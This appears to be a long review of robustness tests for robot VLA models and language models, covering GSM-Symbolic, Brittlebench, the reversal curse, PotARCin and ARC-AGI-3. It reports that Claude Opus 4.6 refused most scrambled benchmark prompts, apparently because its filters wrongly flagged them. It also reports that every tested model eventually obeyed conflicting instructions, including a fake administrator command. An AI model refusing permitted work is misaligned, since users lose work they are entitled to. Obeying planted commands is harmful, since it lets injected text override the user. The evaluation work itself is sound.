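Moving the target object hurt the models much more than adding distractors did. Two later experiments in simulation examined this more closely.

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to grasp whichever of five objects the instruction named. When each object stayed within its own patch of 4 by 6 centimetres, the model succeeded 90% of the time. When the objects could be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 centimetres, it succeeded 2% of the time, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations with equally random placement. Training and test conditions matched in both cases, so distribution shift did not cause the drop. The result suggests that the high score in the easier version came largely from the objects' predictable positions.

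The researchers then tested a shift directly by training the model with each object in only three of five regions. Success was 44% when the objects were in familiar regions and 0% when they were in the other two, although the model had seen every object and every region. The arm ended up near the right object in all of the familiar trials and 2% of the unfamiliar ones. It still grasped some object in 31% of the unfamiliar trials, so the model had kept part of the grasping skill but lost the connection to the instruction.

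π0.5, the successor to π0, has a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues quote its results on LIBERO-PRO, another modified version of LIBERO. It succeeded in 96.0% of tests with substituted objects but only 20.8% when objects swapped positions. When the task itself changed but the scene did not, it succeeded in 0.8%.

### Retraining and newer models

Broader training data also helped robots, though more with some changes than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied scenes. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with new starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

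The gain with cameras was also narrower than it looks. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the retrained model on a different set of camera positions, where it averaged 65.2%, with 88.1% on the smallest changes of view and 42.1% on the largest.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues reported results for a new model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 77.2% of the LIBERO-Plus tests with a moved camera and 68.4% of those with a new starting pose, far better than most earlier models. But it succeeded in only 53.5% of tests with new lighting and 55.6% of those with new backgrounds, where OpenVLA-OFT had scored around 90%. Its overall score, 69.2%, was almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. So not all VLAs struggle with moved cameras and new starting poses, and models with opposite weaknesses can have similar overall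 scores.

### Physical robots

Simulated tests are easy to run, but simulated scenes differ from real ones in appearance and physics. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore ran 2,331 trials with a real robot arm, each taking about a minute. They fine-tuned π0 on three tabletop tasks, including picking up a blue block and setting a cup upright. Then they tested nearly every reachable combination of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. The fine-tuning demonstrations had covered only two quarters of the table, two of the heights and two of the camera positions.

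The researchers gave partial credit for progress, such as moving towards the block or touching it, instead of recording only success or failure. Performance was most sensitive to the object's position, slightly less to the camera's, and least to the height of the table.

That order depends on how much the researchers changed each factor. The new object positions were about 6 inches from the familiar ones and the new camera position was about 2.5 feet away, while the new table height differed by 1 inch and lay between two heights used in training. The robot also did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, although it was trained on the same number of demonstrations at each.

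Liao and colleagues also found that two changes together reduced success by about the sum of their separate reductions. This is compatible with Fei and colleagues' finding that pairs of changes in simulation did more damage than they would if their effects were independent, because Fei and colleagues calculated the independent effect by multiplying success rates. If two changes each reduce success from 100% to 80%, multiplying gives 64% for the pair, while adding the losses gives 60%, so losses that add up are already larger than expected from independent effects.

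*Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a smaller test of π0.5 on a two-armed robot. After fine-tuning, the model moved a cucumber between plates and passed a flower from one hand to the other, each in 9 of 10 trials. The researchers then made three changes, one at a time.

| Condition | Cucumber | Flower | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9/10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| Dim white light plus a cycling coloured light | 7/10 | 5/10 | 60% |
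| Checkered tablecloth | 7/10 | 2/10 | 45% |
| Similar objects beside the target | 4/10 | 3/10 | 35% |

Ten trials are too few to distinguish 9 successes from 7. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop from 18 to 7 successes in 20, but the true success rate with similar objects nearby could plausibly be from about 18% to 57%.

These results are worse than those Li and colleagues found in simulation, where π0.5 succeeded in about 96% of trials with new lighting or textures. The comparison does not isolate the effect of using a real robot, because the tasks were different and a flashing coloured light may be a harsher change than those in the simulator. But it is a reason not to treat lighting and backgrounds as solved problems.

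A change in the instruction can also expose a narrow skill. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, taught a real robot to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by five centimetres. The model π0.5 was almost perfect at both tasks, but it failed when told to rotate the banana, although it had practised the movement and handled the object. The researchers' own model, which processes the object and the skill separately, could reliably do the swapped tasks, so robots that learn from demonstrations can avoid this failure.

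### What one demonstration can repair

Li and colleagues argue that when a robot fails after a camera moves, the movement-planning part of its model may still work but receive image features that no longer match the ones it was trained on. If so, a small correction to those features should restore most of the lost performance.

Their simplest correction adjusts the 2,048 numbers that the image-processing part of π0.5 uses to describe each patch of an image. It multiplies each number by its own adjustable value and adds another, using the same values for every patch. This gives 4,096 adjustable values, in a model with billions. The researchers keep the rest of the model fixed and train the correction on a single human demonstration per task, recorded under the new conditions.

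With unfamiliar camera positions, average success on LIBERO rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. A somewhat larger correction inside the image-processing part, with 4.7 million adjustable values, reached 90.8%, about the same as the 90.3% reached by a standard fine-tuning method with 467 million. Even with the largest changes of view, the larger correction succeeded in 87.9% of trials.

This is strong evidence that the failure with new cameras came mostly from how π0.5 processed images. If the model had lost the ability to plan movements, adjusting a few thousand image values should not have helped so much. The original drop matters much less for a user who can record a new demonstration whenever a camera moves.

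However, the experiment measures adaptation rather than robustness. The corrected model had seen the task from the new viewpoint, and someone had to notice the change, record a demonstration for each task and run the training. A robot whose camera was knocked out of position while it was working would still fail until someone did this. The main tests also covered only visual changes, so they do not show whether one demonstration could fix failures caused by a new starting pose. Much broader retraining had done little to fix those failures in OpenVLA-OFT.

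### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on a production line

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what was then Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. Its best-known result comes from working car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an Apollo 2 humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the Mercedes-Benz line needed them and put them into the matching containers. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

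This result is much better than those of the robustness tests above, and it came from a real factory. Jeff Cardenas, head of the robot's maker, Apptronik, also reported that performance fell only slightly when the system moved to the real line. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Cardenas as saying that a few weeks of additional training beforehand had greatly improved the model. So the result shows what a VLA can do after preparation for a particular job.

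凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas with 960 successes in 1,000 it would almost certainly be above 94%. The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as a success. If each bracket counts as one and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two thirds of the time.

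A production line tests some kinds of variation. Loose brackets lie differently in the bin each time, the required order can change, and the robot has to work with real metal parts in a real building. The additional training could cover these variations, though, and a line keeps much else the same, including the type of part, the positions of the bins and containers, and the wording of the job. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how the robot would perform if a supplier changed the shape of a bracket or someone moved the bins to the other side of the robot.

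A robot that is reliable only under fixed conditions can still be useful in a factory, where engineers can control the setting, but a home offers much less control. Yang and colleagues report that their own model succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials on seven real-robot tasks with the same camera layout as in training, while a version for simulation succeeded in only 9.5% of tests when objects swapped positions.

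Google DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 other real tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93% at closing a toolbox, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. For Gemini Robotics 2, the previous version, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives company figures of 76.3% for picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With a different hand, the robot could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of trials but screw one in only 36%. These figures show jagged capability across tasks. To measure robustness on the car-part job, the company would have to move the bins, change the lighting or substitute a new bracket, and rerun the trials without further training.

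## Experiments that rewrite test questions

Researchers take a test question, change something that should not matter, such as a name, a number, the wording or the layout, and compare a model's accuracy before and after. If new numbers change the correct answer, they recalculate it. The steps to the solution stay the same, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model's success depended partly on details of the original question. Researchers don't need access to the training data, so outsiders can test commercial models this way. They can also test agents, which are models that act over many steps, by paraphrasing their instructions.

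### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Apple, started with 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of elementary-school word problems. The researchers turned each question into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in every template 50 times. They ran the resulting 50 tests, each with 100 questions, on 25 models. Every prompt included eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

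Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One possible reason is contamination, since GSM8K has been public for years and models may have trained on its questions, but three-digit answers were also slightly more common in the new versions. The original scores are also imprecise because they come from only 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions some critics prefer.

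Gemma's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model with a fixed 79% chance of getting each question right would vary more, with a standard deviation of about 4 points on tests of 100 questions. But a model that always solved or always failed each template would have had the same score on all 50 tests, so Gemma's success on some templates depended on which names and numbers filled the blanks.

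In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in the questions, kept them small, and found larger drops in newer models. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 12 to 26 points for DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, three models with openly available weights. On two collections of shorter, more regular problems, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

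However, these drops cover only questions that a model had first answered correctly, so the starting score is always 100%. A model with a 90% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the numbers in the question, would show a 10-point drop. Some of the reported loss could therefore come from random errors rather than sensitivity to the numbers.

### The kiwi problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added statements that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

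The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models in the 2024 study. The two o1 models were early *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
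| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Several models scored about the same when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant statement, though some weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reasoning formally.

A more charitable explanation is that people usually mention things for a reason, so a reader might suppose that Oliver doesn't want to count the small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) tested this idea. Apple had not released the altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, wrote new statements for 945 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each statement was irrelevant. It accepted, for example, a remark that four of the boys in a problem were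 siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one that gave last month's sale price, because a solver might reasonably use that price.

With all the statements included, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed the check, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its recovery must come mostly from clearer questions rather than progress in AI.

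But 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points, and GPT-5.5 chose them. If it makes the same mistakes as other language models about which details matter, it would have thrown out the questions that expose those mistakes. Ambiguous wording probably explains much of the 2024 result, but not every error. One question asked what a shopper should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90, when the right answer was $291.

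### Simple family problems

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked models a question with no extra information to misinterpret: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt type.

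The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Averaged over the four versions of the question, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored well below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

The researchers also asked easier questions about the same kind of family, such as how many girls there are in total. The answer is also M + 1, but models that had almost always failed the original question did well on this one. They could evidently read the problem, recognize that Alice is a girl and add one, but they seem to have missed that she counts as one of her brother's sisters. It is less clear why some versions were so much harder than others, because the numbers changed along with the sentence order, with two versions mentioning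 the brothers first and two the sisters.

The original question had been public since May 2024, so the researchers tested reasoning models on newer questions to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. In one, Alice has some male and some female friends, who are all friends with one another, and the model must say how many female friends one of the male friends has. Reasoning models did much better than conventional models, but for most of them accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the same question. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on the question about friends, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A smaller model trained on R1's written-out reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the question about friends.

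Some reasoning models did not have this problem. The scores of o1-preview and o3-mini varied only weakly and averaged above 70% across the friends question and two harder ones, although contamination could have raised them. The study's main models came out between June 2023 and January 2025, so these results provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Measures of sensitivity to wording

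Suppose a model scores 90% on the original questions. Researchers then add typos at five levels, from light to heavy, and its score falls to 88%, 86%, 84%, 70% and 62%.

- The *mean drop* is the original score minus the average of the new ones: 90 − 78 = 12 points.
- The *worst-case drop* is the original score minus the lowest new one: 90 − 62 = 28 points.
- The *spread* describes how far the new scores differ from one another. The simplest measure is the range between the best and worst, 88 − 62 = 26 points. The standard deviation is another.
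- The *collapse point* is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below a chosen fraction of the original score. If the fraction is 80%, the threshold is 72%, and the model collapses at level four.

The same results can therefore look mild or severe depending on the measure. A single disastrous version can't be seen in the mean drop when several others are harmless, and a collapse point leaves out any loss above the threshold.

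None of these measures says whether a model fails the same questions every time. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure this with a *brittleness score*:

brittleness = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ p(1 − p)

Here pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and p is its overall share of correct answers. A model that solves every version of eight questions and no version of two others scores 0%, while a model that solves eight out of ten versions of every question scores 100%. Both answer 80% of the rewritten questions correctly. Gemma 2 9B's 3-point standard deviation in GSM-Symbolic corresponds to a score of about 54%, if its mistakes on different questions are independent.

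In Brittlebench, the score was about 50% for most of the openly available models and above 25% for the commercial ones. The score is a share of a model's variation, so a model that makes very few mistakes can still have a high score. The score can also include random variation between runs, because the researchers ran each version only once.

### Three studies from 2026

Romanou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. They altered test prompts in ways that occur in everyday use. They added typos and stray spaces, deleted or split words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added personas or emotional phrases, and reworded the questions. Even the strongest models they tested lost several points. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average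 of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by an average of 9.3. Rewording lowered Claude's average score by at most 0.4 points, but GPT-5's fell by 5.7. Typos alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about 2%.

A single type of change altered the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases. A few quotation marks could therefore change which of two models with similar scores someone chooses.

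Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much stranger changes in April. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways:

- Three changes altered words. They put "not not" in front of some, replaced others with their opposites, or wrapped them in meaningless labels.
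- Three mixed the problem with a second one, alternating between them by line, word or character.
- Three reversed the order of the sentences, the words, or the characters within each word.
- Four arranged the text in a grid, where it ran in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth along the rows or columns.

The prompt described every disguise except "not not", which needs no explanation. The test therefore measures both whether a model can follow decoding instructions and whether it can do the mathematics.

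GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but models with openly available weights lost up to 54%. Small details of the layout could have a large effect. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B, an openly available model from Alibaba, scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts.

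Besides the difficulty of decoding a disguised problem, the long output that decoding requires could make a model worse at the mathematics that follows. Golikov and colleagues found a similar effect when they put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five openly available models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) expanded the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests. Five types of change kept the meaning: rewording, typos, formatting, irrelevant sentences and longer background text. A sixth added instructions that conflicted with the task, and a seventh made the question impossible to answer. All but the last had up to five levels of severity. Golsefid defined collapse as accuracy below 80% of the model's original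 score.

The two strongest models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed on the five changes that kept the meaning. The older GPT-4o mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences. Every model eventually collapsed under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to use another method to a fake command from an administrator.

When questions were unanswerable, the four models detected missing information in 92% to 95% of cases, but three of them detected an impossible premise in only 7% or 8%. Those three usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. The smallest model, Microsoft's Phi-4 mini, detected an impossible premise in 47% of cases.

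These last two weaknesses are harder to interpret than a failure caused by typos. A model that obeys a later instruction may be responding to what the user now seems to want, much like a model that leaves out the small kiwis. The prompt also asked for a final number, which may have discouraged models from rejecting the question, although it did not stop them from detecting missing information. Someone relying on the answer would still be better off with a warning.

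### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the three experiments.

| Study | Questions | Reasoning before the answer | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Multiple choice in several subjects | Little or none in the main tests | Worst-case drop |
| Golikov and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Extensive | Mean drop |
| Golsefid | Elementary-school mathematics | Default settings | Collapse point |

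Some of the disagreement comes from the measures, and the same model can accurately be described as steady under typos or as losing several points from them. o4-mini started at 98%, so it could have lost 19 points without reaching Golsefid's threshold for a collapse. A loss like Claude's 6.5 points in Brittlebench would not have counted. That 6.5 is also an average of worst cases, and taking the lowest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the loss.

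The models also had very different amounts of time to reason. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which lets it restore the text before doing the mathematics. Romanou and colleagues ran the older GPT-5 at its lowest setting and asked for only the letter of the answer. The two studies also used different models, questions and changes, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning explains GPT-5.4's much smaller loss.

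In the one direct comparison, Romanou and colleagues found that letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy but shrank the average loss from three harmful word changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Longer reasoning might help more with a cipher, which a model can undo exactly, than with a deleted word, which it has to guess.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average in the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, about as much as the weakest openly available models, because it refused to process most of the prompts with scrambled characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, though they did not test this. Counting a refusal as an error makes sense for a user who needs an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. The benchmark also counts an answer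 as wrong if the model reaches the output limit before finishing. This may have lowered the score of Nemotron-7B, a small Nvidia model that solved none of the puzzles of one type. It wrote an average of 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on those puzzles, where the limit was about 32,000.

The newest models in these experiments came out in the first half of 2026. The experiments' results are weak evidence about models released since September 2026, especially since GPT-5.4's score dropped so little on the disguised problems.

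### Whether the new version is harder for people

A drop in accuracy is evidence of brittleness only if the change would not make the question much harder for a person. These studies mostly assume that it would not. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults, and arguably even children, can easily solve the problem about Alice, and Golikov and colleagues call their disguises trivial for a person with pen and paper. Neither group supports its claim with test results from people. New numbers probably leave the Alice problem equally simple for an adult, but someone copying a long competition problem out of a zigzag grid, character by character, may well make a mistake.

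Romanou and colleagues had three experts check samples of the rewrites most likely to alter a question's meaning, and used a language model to check a larger set. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the rewrite kept all the crucial information. This is good evidence that the questions could still be answered, but a rewrite can keep all that information and still be harder to read.

A better test would give the original questions to one group of people and the rewritten ones to another, with the same instructions and time limit, and compare the drop in scores with the model's. If a model falls from 95% to 75% and people fall from 90% to 72%, the new version is probably just harder. If people stay at 90%, the model's drop is much stronger evidence of brittleness. The kiwi problem would be a good place to start, since the models' answers alone can't show how many people would leave out the five small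 kiwis.

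## Experiments on related and unfamiliar tasks

Besides rewriting questions, which leaves the task the same, researchers have changed the task itself to test whether a model can use a fact or rule in a new way, or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also learns who her son is, but language models often failed to make this connection. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent 33% of the time.

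Text about the parents is rarer than text about the celebrities, which might explain part of this gap. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on statements about invented people that always gave the person's name first, for example that a certain person directed a certain film. When asked who had directed the film, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

The way models learn may explain this. Training on a sentence that starts with the director and ends with the film makes the film more probable after the director's name, but it does not directly make the director more probable after the film's title. The inference itself is not too hard for the models, since they can usually reverse a statement in the prompt. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by also training models on text in reverse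 order.

It is unclear how much the reversal curse persists in the models of late 2026. Questions about celebrities are no longer a good test, because a newer model's training data may state the same fact in both directions, or the model may look it up. A convincing retest would need invented facts and a model without web access.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can't safely assume a language model that defines a term well will also recognize examples of it, as a teacher usually can with a student. An exam for people can be short because people tend to misunderstand a concept in predictable ways, so a few good questions expose most misunderstandings. A model that misunderstands the concept in some other way could pass the same exam.

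The researchers tested whether models that could define a concept could also classify examples of it, write new ones and edit faulty ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then completed an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme. The researchers call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

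Models are trained on many definitions of rhyme schemes, so a correct definition might be little more than recall. When a model has to work out a rule for itself, recall is a less likely explanation for a correct answer.

### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) builds such a test from 400 public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version of François Chollet's benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the second grid.

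Beger and colleagues added five other uses of the rule:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that carries out the rule and works on about 300 further grids.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule, without a single mistake.
- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, while staying fairly close to it.
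- **Inversion:** find a first grid that would produce a given second grid. In the example, this means putting the grey cells back in the right places.

Each question came in a new conversation with the same example pairs, so the model had to infer the rule again every time. The table gives percentage success rates on the public puzzles and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand. "Original" is the usual ARC question.

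| Model | Public: original | Public: all five uses | New: original | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

On the public puzzles, success fell by 25 to 52 points when a model had to manage all five uses. The ranking of the five models also changed. Kimi K2.5 was the worst at the original puzzles but did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the combined test.

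### How much of the drop is ordinary error

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a model that understands the rule equally well in all of them. Beger and colleagues therefore calculated an *independence baseline*, the success rate to expect if a model's results on the five uses were unrelated. For GPT-5.4 it is

0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 = 0.34

The actual figure, 46.6%, is higher because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others. But GPT-5.4's success rates on the separate uses, from 74% to 85%, were mostly close to its 84% on the original puzzles. The 38-point drop is therefore a poor measure of how much worse it was at using the rules in new ways.

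A comparison with an equal number of attempts is more informative. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and ran each test ten more times. At least one attempt failed in 25.5% of sets of five that covered each use once, and in 20.2% of sets of five that repeated a single use. So repeating one kind of question would have exposed most of the failures, and variety added about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5).

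Even that difference depends heavily on one use, Generation. Without it, the two figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. On the other hand, the researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. This leaves out any puzzle where it solves the original but reliably fails at, say, Inversion, so the check can't be used to estimate how common those puzzles are.

Success on these 20 puzzles was also less reliable than it first appeared. When the researchers drew ten new sets of questions for each puzzle, GPT-5.4 passed 70% of the sets overall but failed at least one set on 15 of the puzzles.

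### Whether models contradict their own rules

Beger and colleagues then compared each model's program with its answers to the other questions, using only programs that solved the puzzle's own grids. On the public puzzles, the programs agreed with 99.1% of the models' correct answers but only 21.1% of their incorrect ones. The researchers treat this as evidence that models often state a rule correctly and then contradict it.

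A correct program will always disagree with a wrong answer, so the 21.1% is less striking than it sounds. It is still evidence against the explanation that the models were faithfully applying a slightly mistaken rule. If that were the main cause, the programs would have made the same mistakes much more often.

A better measure of the problem is how often a model gave a wrong answer on a puzzle for which it could write a correct program. The study's counts, added up over the five models, give these error rates:

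| Use | Public puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (each pair judged) | 7% | 19% |
| Generation | 16% | 40% |
| Inversion | 10% | 30% |

This is fairly good evidence of Potemkin understanding, especially on the new puzzles, though the counts there are small. The test is also somewhat unnatural, because the model did not have its program in view when it answered the other questions, whereas a person who had just written down a rule would probably remember it.

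### Limits of the PotARCin results

No model managed all five uses on more than 8% of the new puzzles. One likely reason is contamination of the public set. Beger and colleagues note reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o3 had trained on those puzzles, and other models probably had too. But the researchers also judge the new puzzles harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so the results don't show how much each cause contributed.

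It is also unclear how well people would do at the five other uses, one of which requires programming, because the researchers did not measure this. They kept a new puzzle if at least one team member other than its author solved the original question. Some of the "wrong" pairs in Classification might fit a different rule that explains the examples equally well.

The researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning settings to save money. This probably matters a lot, since Claude's success on all five uses of the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when they turned off its extended reasoning. All five models are also older than the best models of late 2026.

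### Intelligence as learning efficiency

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to go with a definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Skill alone is not enough on this view, because a developer can produce it with more data. A system that learns to play chess well in five games is more intelligent than one that needs five million, even if they end up equally strong.

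The benchmark was meant to keep practice from helping by giving every puzzle its own rule. This worked for several years. The winner of the first public competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and the best score in 2024 was 53.5%. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. That year's winner scored 24%, but by December 2026 the top score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

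Some of the progress may have come from practice after all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the benchmarks, describes how in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After the model has trained on millions of these, a private puzzle may no longer be very new to it. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a grid to the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

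### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, choosing private games that work differently from the public ones.

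The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 115%

where a is the number of actions the AI system took, and h is the median number among people who completed the level on their first try. A system that uses twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

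Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose people need 20 actions on each level, and a system completes only the first three, in 20, 40 and 25 actions. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 64%, so its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 64%) ÷ 15 = 22.8%

A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6 ÷ 15 = 40% in this example. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

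The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience of the game the model needs, in line with Chollet's definition, and excludes the amount of computation.

### Scores below 1%

At the launch, none of the four leading models that the Foundation tested reached 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

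The Foundation examined 160 recordings of these two models and described three common failures. In the most frequent one, a model identified what an action did but never its purpose. In a game about painting, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it did not work out that it should combine these actions to copy the target picture.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at bricks, and wasted moves testing that idea.

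Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets until the run ended.

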